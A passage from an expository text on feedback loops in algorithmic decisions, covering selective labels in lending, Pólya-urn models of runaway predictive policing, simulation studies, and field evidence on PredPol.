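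An unsuccessful interview takes a few hours, but a bad loan can damage both the borrower's and the lender's finances. Few courts would release a defendant they thought dangerous in order to improve a dataset.

### Guessing the missing outcomes

Instead of collecting the missing outcomes, developers can infer them. Some developers of hiring models count everyone the firm did not interview as someone it would not have hired. Li and colleagues rejected this approach because it assumes the recruiter's decision was right. They cite earlier work showing that the approach tends to increase bias against racial minorities.

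A better approach gives extra weight to accepted people who resemble the refused ones, but it fails when there are no such people. If every loan officer refuses applicants of a certain kind, for example, there are no outcomes to reweight. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out that standard corrections often fail in this way even if the records contain everything the decision-maker knew. They propose using the experts' agreement in place of the missing label, reasoning that a choice experts make consistently is probably well founded. That is sensible for a diagnosis no competent doctor would dispute, but if the experts share a prejudice, the substituted labels will reproduce it.

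Experts can also estimate the missing outcomes case by case. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for neurological prognosis, where doctors' own forecasts influence which outcomes are observed. It evaluates a model against observed outcomes where these are certain, and elsewhere against experts' estimates of what would have happened. The paper calls these estimates imperfect, and a model that scores well on them may match the doctors' judgment without predicting the true outcomes correctly.

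Missing outcomes can also hide unfairness. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) examines what happens when a lender measures the gap between two groups using only the people it approved. Under one common standard, equality of opportunity, people who would repay should have the same chance of approval in each group. Suppose 100 people in each group would repay, and the lender approves 90 in one group and 50 in the other, a true gap of 40 percentage points. Among approved applicants, the approval rate is 100% in both groups, so the measured gap is always zero. For two other standards in the paper, the measured gap can vary, but a measured gap of zero does not guarantee that the true gap is zero.

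Valdrighi and colleagues don't claim that an unbiased estimate is impossible, only that it is hard to obtain. Their remedy is a label predictor, a second model that fills in the outcomes of refused applicants. If the gap of interest is the difference between the shares of groups A and B who would repay, then

measured gap = true gap + (*r*<sub>A</sub> × *e*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub> × *e*<sub>B</sub>),

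where *r* is the share of a group that the lender refuses and *e* is the predictor's average error for those people. Suppose the predictor underestimates repayment by 10 points among refused applicants in both groups, and the lender refuses 60% of group A and 20% of group B. The estimate for A is then 6 points too low and the estimate for B is 2 points too low, so the measured gap is wrong by 4 points even though the predictor is equally wrong about both groups.

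The lender can keep the true gap within 5 points by keeping the measured gap and the error term within 2.5 points each. It can't observe the predictor's error on refused people, but it can use similar people it accepted in the past to calculate a limit that the error probably won't exceed. This again requires that such people exist. The researchers' algorithm, SELLF, therefore discourages the lender from separating accepted and refused applicants too sharply, which in practice means approving some riskier ones.

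SELLF was tested on a simulated lender. Each borrower had a credit score from 1 to 10, which rose after a repayment and fell after a default, and a single loan was profitable on average only if the chance of repayment exceeded 80%. An algorithm optimized for profit alone produced a true gap of 38 points in equality of opportunity. Three others were designed to limit the gap but measured it only among approved applicants, and their true gaps were 30 to 41 points. SELLF reduced the gap to 3 points.

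The improvement was expensive. Each simulated lender started with 1,000 units of money. The profit-seeking lender reached 1,625 and SELLF reached 1,246, so SELLF made about 60% less profit. Exploration probably accounts for only part of that difference, because a fairness algorithm that had access to every true outcome, and so did not need to explore, reached 1,157. In a simulation of school admissions, neither SELLF nor the algorithm with full information reduced the gap below 12 points, partly because admission decisions had less influence on who was qualified.

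SELLF learns by making decisions about people, which Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge may not be feasible where the stakes are high. They leave for future work a version that learns only from historical records.

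## A mathematical model of runaway patrol allocation

Police records have a gap like the one in a lender's files, because officers see little of what happens in places they do not patrol. The records include both discovered incidents, which are crimes recorded because police were present, and reported incidents, which residents brought to their attention. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) points out that sending more police to an area produces more discovered incidents there even if the crime rate stays the same.

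The earlier example of two equally dangerous districts did not show how uneven the split of patrols can become once the crimes that patrols discover enter the data. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) works this out with a model simple enough to solve on paper.

### One officer and two districts

The model is an urn, a container of coloured balls from which someone draws at random. It holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for district A and black for district B. The police force has a single officer, and each day goes as follows:

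1. Someone draws a ball. If it is red, the officer patrols A, and if it is black, B.
2. The officer discovers a crime with a probability equal to that district's crime rate.
3. The ball goes back into the urn. If the officer discovered a crime, a new ball of the same colour goes in too.

The share of red balls is therefore both the model's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes to A. Ensign and colleagues want this share to match A's true share of crime, so that a district with 60% of the crime gets 60% of the patrols.

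In the model, the officer is also equally good at discovering crime in both districts and records it accurately, so any distortion in the results must come from the loop itself. The first version of the model leaves out residents' reports.

### Equal crime rates

Suppose both districts have a crime rate of 10%, and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The first recorded crime is equally likely to be in A or B. If it is in A, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the next recorded crime will be in A with probability 2/3. The chance that the first two are both in A is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that both are in B is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one in each. More generally, after any number of recorded crimes, every possible split between the districts is equally likely.

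Each new ball changes the shares less than the one before, because the urn is fuller. The share of red balls therefore settles, but chance determines where. One city might end up sending 15% of its patrols to A and an identical city 80%. The crime rate affects only how quickly the share settles, since nothing changes on days when the officer finds no crime.

For other starting counts, *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub>, the final share *x* is a random draw from a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

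*x*<sup>*n*<sub>A</sub> − 1</sup> × (1 − *x*)<sup>*n*<sub>B</sub> − 1</sup>.

The density is flat if the urn starts with one ball of each colour, because both exponents are zero, and it has a narrow peak close to the starting share if the urn starts with many. Ensign and colleagues took starting counts of 609 and 379 from the two districts with the most recorded incidents in Kristian Lum and William Isaac's simulation of drug policing in Oakland, California. If those districts had equal crime rates, the first district's final share would average 61.6% and fall between about 58.6% and 64.7% in 95% of cases. The police would send roughly 62% of patrols there indefinitely, because that was the district's share of the old records.

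Both cases show path dependence, meaning that early chance events or starting conditions determine where a process ends. The outcome depends on chance when there are few records at the start and on those records when there are many. An officer who chose a district by tossing a fair coin each day would eventually find that the two districts had equal crime rates.

### Unequal crime rates

Now suppose the crime rate is 10% in A and 11% in B. The correct share for B is 11/21, or 52.4%. If the urn is evenly split, B's chance of getting the next ball is also 52.4%, so the share begins to move in the right direction. But once B has 52.4% of the balls, its chance of getting the next one is

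(0.524 × 11) / (0.524 × 11 + 0.476 × 10) = 54.8%.

B's share of patrols therefore rises past the correct level. B gets more patrols because it has more records, and each patrol there is also more likely to find a crime, so the model counts B's higher crime rate repeatedly. Whenever B's share of the balls is below 100%, its chance of gaining the next ball is higher than that share. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share of patrols tends to 100%, whatever the starting counts.

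In medicine, this is a reason to use the urn. *Asymptotics in response-adaptive designs generated by a two-color, randomly reinforced urn* (May and Flournoy, 2009) studies clinical trials that assign each patient to one of two treatments by drawing a ball, then add balls of that colour if the patient responds well. The urn eventually assigns almost every new patient to the better treatment.

Whether the same result is a fault in policing depends on the goal. If the goal is to discover as many crimes as possible, and the hundredth patrol in B is as productive as the first, the officer should always go to B. Ensign and colleagues justify their proportional goal by imagining a force with exactly enough officers to stop every crime, which few forces have. A better objection is that A has nearly as much crime as B but ends up with no police. The records would also mislead anyone who used them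 to compare the districts, since almost all the new entries would come from B.

### How long a takeover takes

Ensign and colleagues prove what happens to the urn's mix of balls in the long run, but not how quickly it happens. The estimates below are not theirs. They follow the urn's average path and ignore random variation, which matters a great deal when the urn holds few balls.

In the time that A's count grows by 1%, B's count grows by 1.1%, because a patrol in B is 1.1 times as likely to find a crime. Compounding these growth rates gives

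*n*<sub>B</sub> / *n*<sub>B0</sub> = (*n*<sub>A</sub> / *n*<sub>A0</sub>)<sup>*c*<sub>B</sub>/*c*<sub>A</sub></sup>,

where *n*<sub>A0</sub> and *n*<sub>B0</sub> are the starting counts and *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> are the crime rates. The survey of urn theory by Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, includes a proof that the two counts do follow a power law of this kind.

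If each district starts with one record, B reaches a 60% share after about 140 records and 75% after about 236,000. Reaching 90% takes about 35 billion records, or nearly 900 million years at one patrol a day. Starting with 100 records in each district multiplies these record counts by 100. May and Flournoy's results imply a similar pace. After *n* patrols, A's share is eventually proportional to *n*<sup>−1/11</sup>, so halving it takes about 2,000 times as many patrols.

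One district takes over the patrols faster when the crime rates are further apart. The two Oakland districts had an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 incidents of drug use a day. If one patrol a day discovers crimes at those rates, the higher-rate district's share of patrols takes about 770 years to rise from 62% to 90%. An urn that keeps every record therefore has a runaway loop in theory, but the loop would take too long to run its course in any real police force.

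### Why forgetting speeds it up

Real prediction software gives old records less weight or drops them altogether. PredPol, the crime-prediction product mentioned earlier, adapted a formula that seismologists use for aftershocks. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, divided police districts into boxes 150 metres square and estimated the rate of crime in each box at time *t* as

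*λ*(*t*) = *μ* + Σ *θω*e<sup>−*ω*(*t* − *t*<sub>*i*</sub>)</sup>,

where the sum covers every earlier crime in the box and *t*<sub>*i*</sub> is the time of each one. The background rate *μ* reflects how much crime the box usually has. Each crime also raises the expected rate for a while. On average it triggers *θ* further crimes, and *ω* sets how quickly the effect fades. If *θ* is 0.2 and *ω* is 0.1 per day, for example, a burglary today adds 0.02 crimes per day to the forecast, and half of that increase is gone within a week.

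The software refitted the formula every morning to the previous 365 days of records, and the police received a map of the 20 highest-scoring boxes. The formula has no term for where officers have been. That omission is not a problem for earthquakes because, in a remark that *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* quotes, "you have seismographs everywhere". But officers cover only a few places at a time, and the forecast determines which ones.

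To imitate this limited memory, Ensign and colleagues gave each ball in the urn a 1% chance of disappearing each day. They ran the Oakland case 1,000 times for 1,000 simulated days, and the busier district's share of patrols moved toward 100%. On the average path, it reaches 90% after a little over two years, compared with 770 years without this fading. Fading speeds up the change because it keeps the urn at about 350 balls, so new records continue to move the share. Otherwise, the urn keeps filling up and each new record matters less. Ensign and colleagues report similar results without fading. The share does move in the same direction, but on the average path the busier district would have only about 70% of patrols after 1,000 days.

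Forgetting can also send all patrols to the district with less crime. With crime rates of 10% and 11% and the same fading, the urn holds only about ten balls. If one district loses its last ball, the officer never goes there again. A rough calculation suggests that if each district starts with five balls, one typically loses all of them within about two years, and in roughly four cases out of ten it is the district with more crime.

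Fading does not lead to a takeover in every urn. Mori, Hisakado and Nakayama (2021) found in *Pólya urn with memory kernel and asymptotic behaviors of autocorrelation function* that the share keeps returning to its average in an urn with exponentially fading memory. *A Finite Memory Interacting Pólya Contagion Network and its Approximating Dynamical Systems* (2020) shows one way to prevent extinction, which is to keep the starting balls permanently and remove only the added ones after a fixed time. PredPol's formula has no equivalent of these permanent balls. It estimates even the background rate from the past year's records, so an area with no recorded crime in that year gets a forecast of zero.

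### Adding residents' reports

So far the officer has been the only source of records. Residents also report crime, whether or not the officer is there, so their reports keep adding balls for both districts. Ensign and colleagues give reported incidents a weight *w* and discovered incidents a weight 1 − *w*, and assume that both occur at the true crime rates.

Let *x* be the share of patrols going to A. Every day, reports add *w* × *c*<sub>A</sub> to A's count on average. Discoveries add (1 − *w*) × *c*<sub>A</sub>, but only on the share *x* of days when the officer is there. The same reasoning applies to B. The urn settles where A's share of the new balls equals its share of the balls already there:

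*x* / (1 − *x*) = *c*<sub>A</sub> × [*w* + (1 − *w*)*x*] / (*c*<sub>B</sub> × [*w* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *x*)]).

If A is the busier district, the solution is

*x* = [*D* − *R* + √((*D* − *R*)² + 4*D* × *w* × *c*<sub>A</sub>)] / (2*D*),

where *D* = (1 − *w*)(*c*<sub>A</sub> − *c*<sub>B</sub>) is the weighted difference in discovered crime and *R* = *w*(*c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>) is the weighted total of reported crime. The version that Ensign and colleagues print holds only when B is the busier district.

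With the Oakland rates and equal weights, *D* is 0.435, *R* is 3.255 and *w* × *c*<sub>A</sub> is 1.845. The formula then gives

*x* = (−2.82 + √(7.95 + 3.21)) / 0.87 = 0.599.

The busier district gets about 60% of patrols, compared with a correct share of 3.69/6.51 = 56.7%. Other weights give the following results.

| Weight of reported incidents | Patrols sent to the busier district |
|---|---|
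| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 96.9% |
| 10% | 77.6% |
| 50% | 59.9% |
| 90% | 57.0% |
| 100% | 56.7% |

Even a small weight on reports prevents a complete takeover and stops the starting counts from affecting the final share. Pemantle describes an extreme version in which each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and one of the other colour. The urn still approaches an even split, but so slowly that halving the remaining imbalance takes about 2<sup>500</sup> times as many draws. A model with very few reports could also stay far from its limit throughout its use.

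Ensign and colleagues observe that the urn comes close to the correct answer when one district has far more crime than the other, but this is true only for the high-crime district. If A has ten times as much crime as B and the weights are equal, A gets 94.9% of patrols instead of 90.9%. B gets 5.1% instead of 9.1%, so it loses almost half its patrols.

In practice, the weight depends on which data a police force puts into its software. The National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025) lists calls for service, arrests and all reported crimes as possible inputs, and notes that the choice affects the output. In the Los Angeles trial, Mohler and colleagues predicted burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which police mostly learn about from victims. Judging by the urn model, the loop would be much weaker for these crimes than for drug offences, which officers usually have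 to find themselves.

### Discarding some of the discoveries

Ensign and colleagues propose a simple correction, which is to draw a second ball whenever the officer discovers a crime and add the new record to the urn only if the second ball differs in colour from the first. If 90% of patrols go to A, this rule discards 90% of the crimes discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B.

Suppose both districts have a crime rate of 10%, and the police make 1,000 patrols, 900 in A and 100 in B. They discover 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. After the discards, nine records remain from each district, matching their equal crime rates. In general, A gains a ball with probability *x* × *c*<sub>A</sub> × (1 − *x*), and B with probability (1 − *x*) × *c*<sub>B</sub> × *x*. The patrol shares cancel out, so the new balls arrive in proportion to the crime rates.

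Survey statisticians use a related method called inverse-probability weighting. If a survey is nine times as likely to include city residents as rural ones, each rural answer counts nine times as much. For the 1,000 patrols, this means keeping every record and dividing each district's count of discoveries by its share of patrols, which gives 90/0.9 = 100 and 10/0.1 = 100. Discarding records gives the same ratio on average, but in this example it throws away 82 of the 100 discoveries. With weighting, however, a single lucky find can distort the estimate, because one discovery in a district that gets 1% of patrols counts as 100.

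Reported incidents need no such adjustment, because they do not depend on where the officer goes. With the Oakland rates, discarding discovered incidents is enough to bring the mixed urn to the correct 56.7%. Ensign and colleagues also give more weight to reports from the district the officer did not visit, but the calculation does not require this.

The correction can work even when the urn starts far from the correct proportions. One simulation paired Oakland's busiest district, which had 609 old records, with a randomly chosen district that had seven. The first district began with 99% of the balls, although its correct share was 61%. The corrected urn moved towards 61%, while the ordinary urn, which used only discovered incidents, moved towards 100%.

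Ensign and colleagues also tested the correction on an implementation of PredPol. Each simulated day, the program trained on the previous 180 days of incidents and predicted a crime rate for each of two districts. A random draw weighted by those predictions decided where the police went. The researchers ran the year-long simulation 300 times. Without the correction, the share of patrols varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct value, even when they added many reported incidents. When they filtered out discovered incidents before passing the data to PredPol, the predictions fluctuated around the correct value, though they were still noisy. A police force could apply this filter to software whose code it cannot inspect, as long as it knows how likely each district was to get a patrol.

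That condition is hard to meet. The simulation gave both districts some chance of a visit, whereas PredPol's map in Los Angeles listed only the top 20 boxes. If officers never visit a box, they discover nothing there, and neither discarding nor weighting can replace the missing records. Favouring the leading district too strongly can also create a runaway loop where proportional patrols would not. In one of Pemantle's examples, the majority colour in three draws decides which colour gains a ball. A district with 60% of the balls then gains the next one 64.8% of the time, and even when two districts have equal crime rates, one eventually receives all the patrols.

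*Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems* (Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues, 2018) breaks the loop by modelling how officers discover crime. In one version, each officer catches one offender if there is one left to catch. If five officers go to a district and catch three offenders, the police know there were exactly three, but if three officers catch three, there may have been more. The algorithm uses both kinds of day to estimate each district's average number of offenders, then plans the next deployment from those estimates.

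Unlike Ensign and colleagues' proportional rule, it is also designed to give offenders the same chance of being caught in every district. The researchers prove that it reaches the best such allocation if daily crime counts follow a known type of distribution. Without an assumption of that kind, any algorithm with the same guarantee would at some point have to send vast numbers of officers to each district in turn. Counts of crimes reported to the police in Philadelphia from 2006 to 2016 fitted the assumed distribution well, but this test could not cover unreported crimes.

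### When the records are skewed to begin with

The correction removes the effect of where patrols go, but it does not account for differences between districts in the share of crimes that officers notice and record. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but a patrol is twice as likely to record an offence in A as in B. The ordinary urn sends every patrol to A. The corrected urn sends two thirds of them there, which is closer to the correct share of half but still too high.

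Unequal reporting causes the same kind of error, as in the Bogotá simulation. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum uses this problem to answer the objection that PredPol relies on crime reports, not arrests. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail when discovery and reporting do not track the true crime rates.

The correction also assumes that a district's discovery rate stays the same however many patrols it gets, but officers who expect trouble in an area may stop more people there. In an extreme case, a patrol's chance of discovering a crime is proportional to the district's share of patrols. The corrected urn then adds a ball for A with probability *x*, as the uncorrected urn does when crime rates are equal, and the final split again depends on the starting counts and luck.

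The urn model leaves out deterrence. If patrols deter offenders, sending more officers to a district reduces crime there and makes the feedback loop a balancing one. Balancing loops can overshoot when the response comes late. *Crime hotspot dynamics in residential burglary models with police response* (2026) simulates police who act on out-of-date burglary figures. Their patrols suppress one hotspot but arrive too late to stop burglary re-emerging elsewhere, so crime levels keep oscillating.

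## Evidence on feedback in predictive policing

Ensign and colleagues proved that, under a few simple rules, patrols can become increasingly concentrated in one district. In a real city, the outcome also depends on how the software ranks places and how many extra crimes each patrol adds to the records. Researchers have studied this feedback mainly through simulation, because few police forces release records of where their officers went.

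### Drug arrests in Oakland

The best-known simulation is in Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016). To estimate drug crime without using police data, they combined a national health survey with a computer-generated population that matched Oakland's demographics. Estimated drug use was similar across the city, but in 2010 two areas with mostly non-white, low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as places outside them.

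Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published formula on the police's drug records for every day of 2011. The formula would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. This part of the study had no feedback loop, because the simulated patrols added nothing to the records.

In a second run, the researchers added 20% to the crimes observed in a grid square whenever the formula targeted it, and fed the larger number back into the formula. The gap between the forecasts for targeted squares and for the rest of the city grew wider than it had without the additions.

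The racial disparity result depends on drug-use estimates from a national survey, which may not fit Oakland exactly. The feedback result does not depend on these estimates because, as the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) told critics, the extra crimes that police discover in targeted areas would make even a representative dataset unrepresentative. But it does assume that police record 20% more crime in the squares they target. Even a square targeted every day therefore records at most 1.2 times as much crime as it otherwise would, so its forecast should eventually level off. The simulation also used drug crimes, which PredPol said its software left out.

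### Equal crime, unequal patrols

Two later studies used invented cities with the same amount of crime everywhere, so any lasting difference in patrols had to come from old records, chance or the feedback loop. In *Bias in algorithms* (2022), the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) began with two districts where residents reported no crimes and patrols were initially split 20% to 80%.

When patrols followed each district's share of recorded crime, the patrol split stayed at 20/80, which preserved the initial error. When naive Bayes, a simple machine learning model, made the predictions, the split reached 0/100 after about 40 weeks. In ten naive Bayes runs that started from an even split, five ended with every patrol in the first district and five with every patrol in the second. Some of these runs took 75 weeks to reach that point, and one took more than 400.

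FRA concludes that machine learning models amplify small random differences. That fits the earlier urn example, in which the leading colour gains more than its proportional share. However, a runaway loop can also occur without machine learning. In FRA's simulation, the proportional rule also produced one when the districts' true crime rates differed and residents reported about 10% of crimes or fewer.

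Most patrols could also go to the district with less crime. This could happen if true crime was nearly equal in the two districts, but residents of one reported more than twice as large a share of crimes as residents of the other. It could also happen if officers could see crime more easily in one district.

FRA's second simulation used a PredPol-style formula to forecast crime in 25 neighbourhoods and concentrated patrols in the five with the highest forecasts. All 25 had the same true crime rate, but five began with 50% more recorded crime. Within a year, the forecasts for those five had risen and the forecasts for the others had fallen. Forecasts for the top five also became too high when the historical records matched the true crime rates exactly.

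The two simulations disagree about how much old records matter. In the simulation with two districts, the starting split was the least important factor, but in the one with 25, the old records decided the outcome. The cutoff probably explains the difference, since any district in the top five gets the extra patrols, however small its lead. FRA also assumed that a police visit made officers five times as likely to detect a crime, a far stronger effect than Lum and Isaac's 20%. FRA chose its figure for convenience rather than measuring it.

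In *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022) simulated crimes scattered at random over a grid of 1,600 cells. The police recorded a fixed share of crimes everywhere, plus an additional share where PredPol's formula predicted more crime. Crime stayed random throughout, but after 48 days the cells had split into a heavily recorded group and a lightly recorded one. The split was visible by day 10. It did not appear when the fixed share was higher and patrols added little to it, or in a small test where patrols added no records.

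A test on more realistic data was inconclusive. Chapman and colleagues call these data Kent-like but built them from the crime profile of Hackney, a London borough. With few crimes per cell, the forecasts reinforced themselves less, but the formula also failed to settle and recorded crime had little relation to true crime. One of the random-data runs, by contrast, had 16,000 crimes a day, or ten per cell. A feedback loop that forms within days at that density might take much longer to form at ordinary crime levels, if it forms at all.

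### Prediction software and ordinary crime maps

Police forces without prediction software usually still send patrols to hot spots, which they find by mapping recent crime. These maps use the same records as the software, so they can produce the same feedback loop. Semsar and colleagues compared the two approaches in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, the 2026 study of Baltimore mentioned earlier.

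A simulation study compared PredPol's formula with two versions of a standard mapping method, which turns recorded crimes into a smooth map of crime density. One version used only the past month of records, and the other used at least a year. The study used each method to assign officers to Baltimore's neighbourhoods for 300 simulated days, starting on 1 January 2019. The crimes came from the city's database, and on the first day each method could use all the recorded crimes in its period. After that, new crimes entered the records only if officers detected them or residents reported them.

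In the simulation, each officer has a 50% chance of detecting any crime in the neighbourhood they patrol, so two officers detect 75% of crimes between them. In half of the scenarios, residents also report 40% of crimes. The police then learn of 40% of crimes in a neighbourhood with no officers and 70% in a neighbourhood with one. The researchers ran the simulation 20 times for each of eight scenarios, which varied in whether residents reported crimes, whether the city had 40 or 400 officers, and whether the data covered all crimes or only aggravated assaults.

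PredPol did best on average. Officers allocated by PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight scenarios. The gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in average share of officers was smallest under PredPol in five scenarios, and the gap in officers relative to crime was smallest in six. PredPol also spread officers most evenly across individual neighbourhoods in six scenarios. The one-month map, which is closest to ordinary police practice, spread them least evenly in all eight.

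PredPol also deteriorated more often. The table gives the number of scenarios, out of eight, in which each gap widened over the 300 days.

| Gap | PredPol | One-month map | Longer map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between neighbourhoods, in officers relative to crime or in number of officers | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Between Black and White neighbourhoods, in officers relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Between Black and White neighbourhoods, in share of officers | 4 | 2 | 2 |

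PredPol changed fastest on most of these measures. The exception was the racial gap in share of officers, where the one-month map changed fastest in five scenarios. By the final day, the longer map detected the most crime in six of the eight scenarios, so PredPol's lead may not last. The longer map probably detected more crime by then because it gave full weight to the complete records it started with, while PredPol's formula gives more weight to recent crimes. Discarding old records speeds up the feedback loop in the urn model in the same way.

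The direction of the drift depended on the crime data. When PredPol used only aggravated assaults, officers moved towards Black neighbourhoods over time. When it used all crimes, they moved towards White neighbourhoods in most scenarios, and the places most often over-policed included Mount Vernon and Canton, which are White, and Sandtown-Winchester, which is Black. These opposite drifts occurred with the same model, whereas Chapman and colleagues attributed the feedback loop to the choice of model.

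Black neighbourhoods still received more officers on average than White neighbourhoods in most simulations, so the drift towards White neighbourhoods at first narrowed the gap. Semsar and colleagues think that a longer run might reverse the gap.

It is hard to tell how much of the change was due to feedback, because the simulation used real crimes, whose locations shifted over the 300 days, and the loop was active in all eight scenarios. A run in which the police learned of every crime would have shown how far the patrols moved because crime itself moved. The simulated officers also had no effect on crime, so deterrence could not create a balancing loop.

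### Arrests in the Los Angeles trial

The strongest field evidence comes from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, officers received a map of 20 small boxes to patrol when they had time. Each division's map was randomly assigned to come from either PredPol's algorithm or a police analyst, and the officers did not know which. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) compared arrests on days with the algorithm's map and days with the analyst's.

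The racial makeup of arrests did not differ significantly between analyst days and algorithm days. In the Southwest division, for example, Black people made up 66% of arrests on analyst days and 67% on algorithm days. But this comparison covers whole divisions, and only about 3% of arrests on analyst days and 6% on algorithm days took place in the boxes, so even a large racial shift inside the boxes would barely change the racial makeup for the whole division.

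Across the three divisions, police made about twice as many arrests inside the boxes on algorithm days as on analyst days (326 versus 169). Recorded crime was about twice as high in the algorithm's boxes, so arrests per recorded crime were similar or lower. The racial makeup of the arrests did not differ significantly, but the numbers are small. In Southwest, Black people accounted for 71 of 102 arrests in the analysts' boxes (70%) and 158 of 208 in the algorithm's (76%). By a rough calculation, these figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about 4 percentage points in the Black share of arrests to a rise of about 17.

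The trial could not have detected a slow feedback loop, however many arrests it included, because it compared single days under the software with single days under the analysts. Suppose the software's patrols gradually distorted the records, raising the Black share of arrests by one percentage point a month. If the analysts worked from the same records, the share would be six points higher on both kinds of day after six months, and the difference between them would still be zero. To detect such a loop, researchers would have to assign whole divisions to one method for a long time and keep their records separate.

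The feedback loop was probably weak in this trial. The formula relied on crimes that victims usually report, so most of the extra arrests would not have affected later forecasts. Patrols may also have deterred crime, which would make the loop a balancing one by lowering later forecasts for the patrolled areas. At the average amount of patrol time, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and by 3.5% with the analysts' maps, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better.

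The trial shows that, on a typical day, arrests across a division were not noticeably more skewed when police used the software than when they used an analyst's map. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot show whether the arrests were fair to begin with, and they warn that the result may not hold for software that uses data on arrests or on offences that police have discretion over. Two of the three researchers, Brantingham and Mohler, co-founded PredPol and were directors of it.

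### What PredPol predicted in use

The Markup (2021), a news organisation, analysed 5.9 million predictions that PredPol made for 38 US police and sheriff's departments between 2018 and 2021, which the company had left on an unsecured server. In 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, the most-targeted neighbourhoods had a larger share of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. In 28, the least-targeted neighbourhoods had a larger share of White residents. In one part of Jacksonville, Texas, with 1,810 residents, the software made 19 predictions a day for nearly two years. PredPol said the city had been misusing the software by setting too many daily shifts.

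These disparities are consistent with a feedback loop, but they could also come from unequal crime, unequal reporting or old police records. The Markup added up each neighbourhood's predictions over the whole period, so its totals cannot show whether targeting became more concentrated as the software learned. The data could be used to test this, since eight of the departments have nearly three years of predictions.

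A feedback loop through patrols also requires officers to act on the predictions. In arrest records that eleven departments gave The Markup, the arrest rate in predicted areas was the same on days with and without a prediction. Officers may have ignored the predictions, or their visits may have led to no additional arrests. This result is compatible with the doubling in Los Angeles, because the trial there compared boxes in different places, while The Markup compared the same places on different days.

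Patrols also make it hard to check whether a prediction was right. If officers visit a box and no crime occurs, either the prediction was wrong or the visit deterred someone. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) therefore excluded every box that officers had visited. This required patrol logs, and only Plainfield, New Jersey, supplied enough of them. Of the 23,631 predictions that remained, fewer than 0.5% matched a reported crime, according to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023).

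That figure is hard to interpret without a comparison, because each prediction covered a box about the size of a city block during one shift, and most blocks have no crime on most shifts. In Los Angeles, the formula predicted about twice as much crime as the analysts did, but it could still have been wrong about most boxes. The Plainfield test is also weak evidence about feedback, because it excluded the visited boxes, where patrols could have changed the records.

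No study has yet shown or ruled out a runaway loop in a police force's own software. To find out, researchers would need several years of predictions and patrol logs, along with crime records that separate incidents police discovered from those reported to them.

### Current use

PredPol has largely disappeared. Kent Police in England suspended it in 2018 after five years, according to the Eticas Foundation, and Los Angeles stopped using it in 2020. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. WIRED reported in 2023 that the company would close at the end of that year and that SoundThinking, which sells gunshot detectors and patrol-planning software, was taking over parts of the business.

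Other place-based systems have stayed in use. When FRA surveyed the field in 2022, the Dutch police were using CAS nationwide. It divides the country into 125-metre squares and colours each by its risk of crime. Some forces in Germany, Austria and Switzerland used Precobs, which forecasts burglaries close to recent ones. Its forecasts, like PredPol's burglary forecasts, should be less prone to feedback than those based on drug arrests. In Britain, Amnesty International reported in February 2025 that almost three quarters of police forces had used some form of predictive policing.

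Some newer systems flag vehicles instead of places. In November 2025, the Associated Press reported that the US Border Patrol was using a nationwide network of licence-plate cameras and an algorithm that flags cars whose routes look suspicious. Agents may then alert local police, who stop the driver for a minor traffic violation such as speeding. If the Border Patrol trains the algorithm on what these stops uncover, the training data will contain almost nothing about drivers who weren't flagged, which is the same problem Rotterdam's welfare model had.

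## Lending decisions that change borrowers, and fairness rules over time

Lending decisions can change the borrowers themselves, whereas patrols in most of the policing simulations changed only the records of crime. A loan may help someone build a good credit history or leave them with a debt they cannot pay, and either result affects whether lenders approve them next time. A rule that treats two groups equally today can therefore widen the gap between them over a few years.

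### How a decision changes the next applicants

A loan most directly affects the borrower's credit score, which rises after repayment and falls after default. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) assumes in its simulations that repaying a loan adds 75 points and defaulting subtracts 150, on a scale from 300 to 850. A refusal can also lower a score, but the paper describes this effect as small compared with that of a default and leaves it out.

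A high interest rate can also cause a default, as in the outcome loop described earlier. A three-year loan of $10,000 costs about $323 a month at 10% interest and $398 at 25%. A borrower with $350 a month to spare can repay the loan at 10% but not at 25%. The size of this effect is hard to measure because lenders charge higher rates to people they already consider risky, so high rates and defaults would go together even if the rates did no harm. In all the lending models below, the interest rate is fixed and the lender decides only whether to approve the loan.

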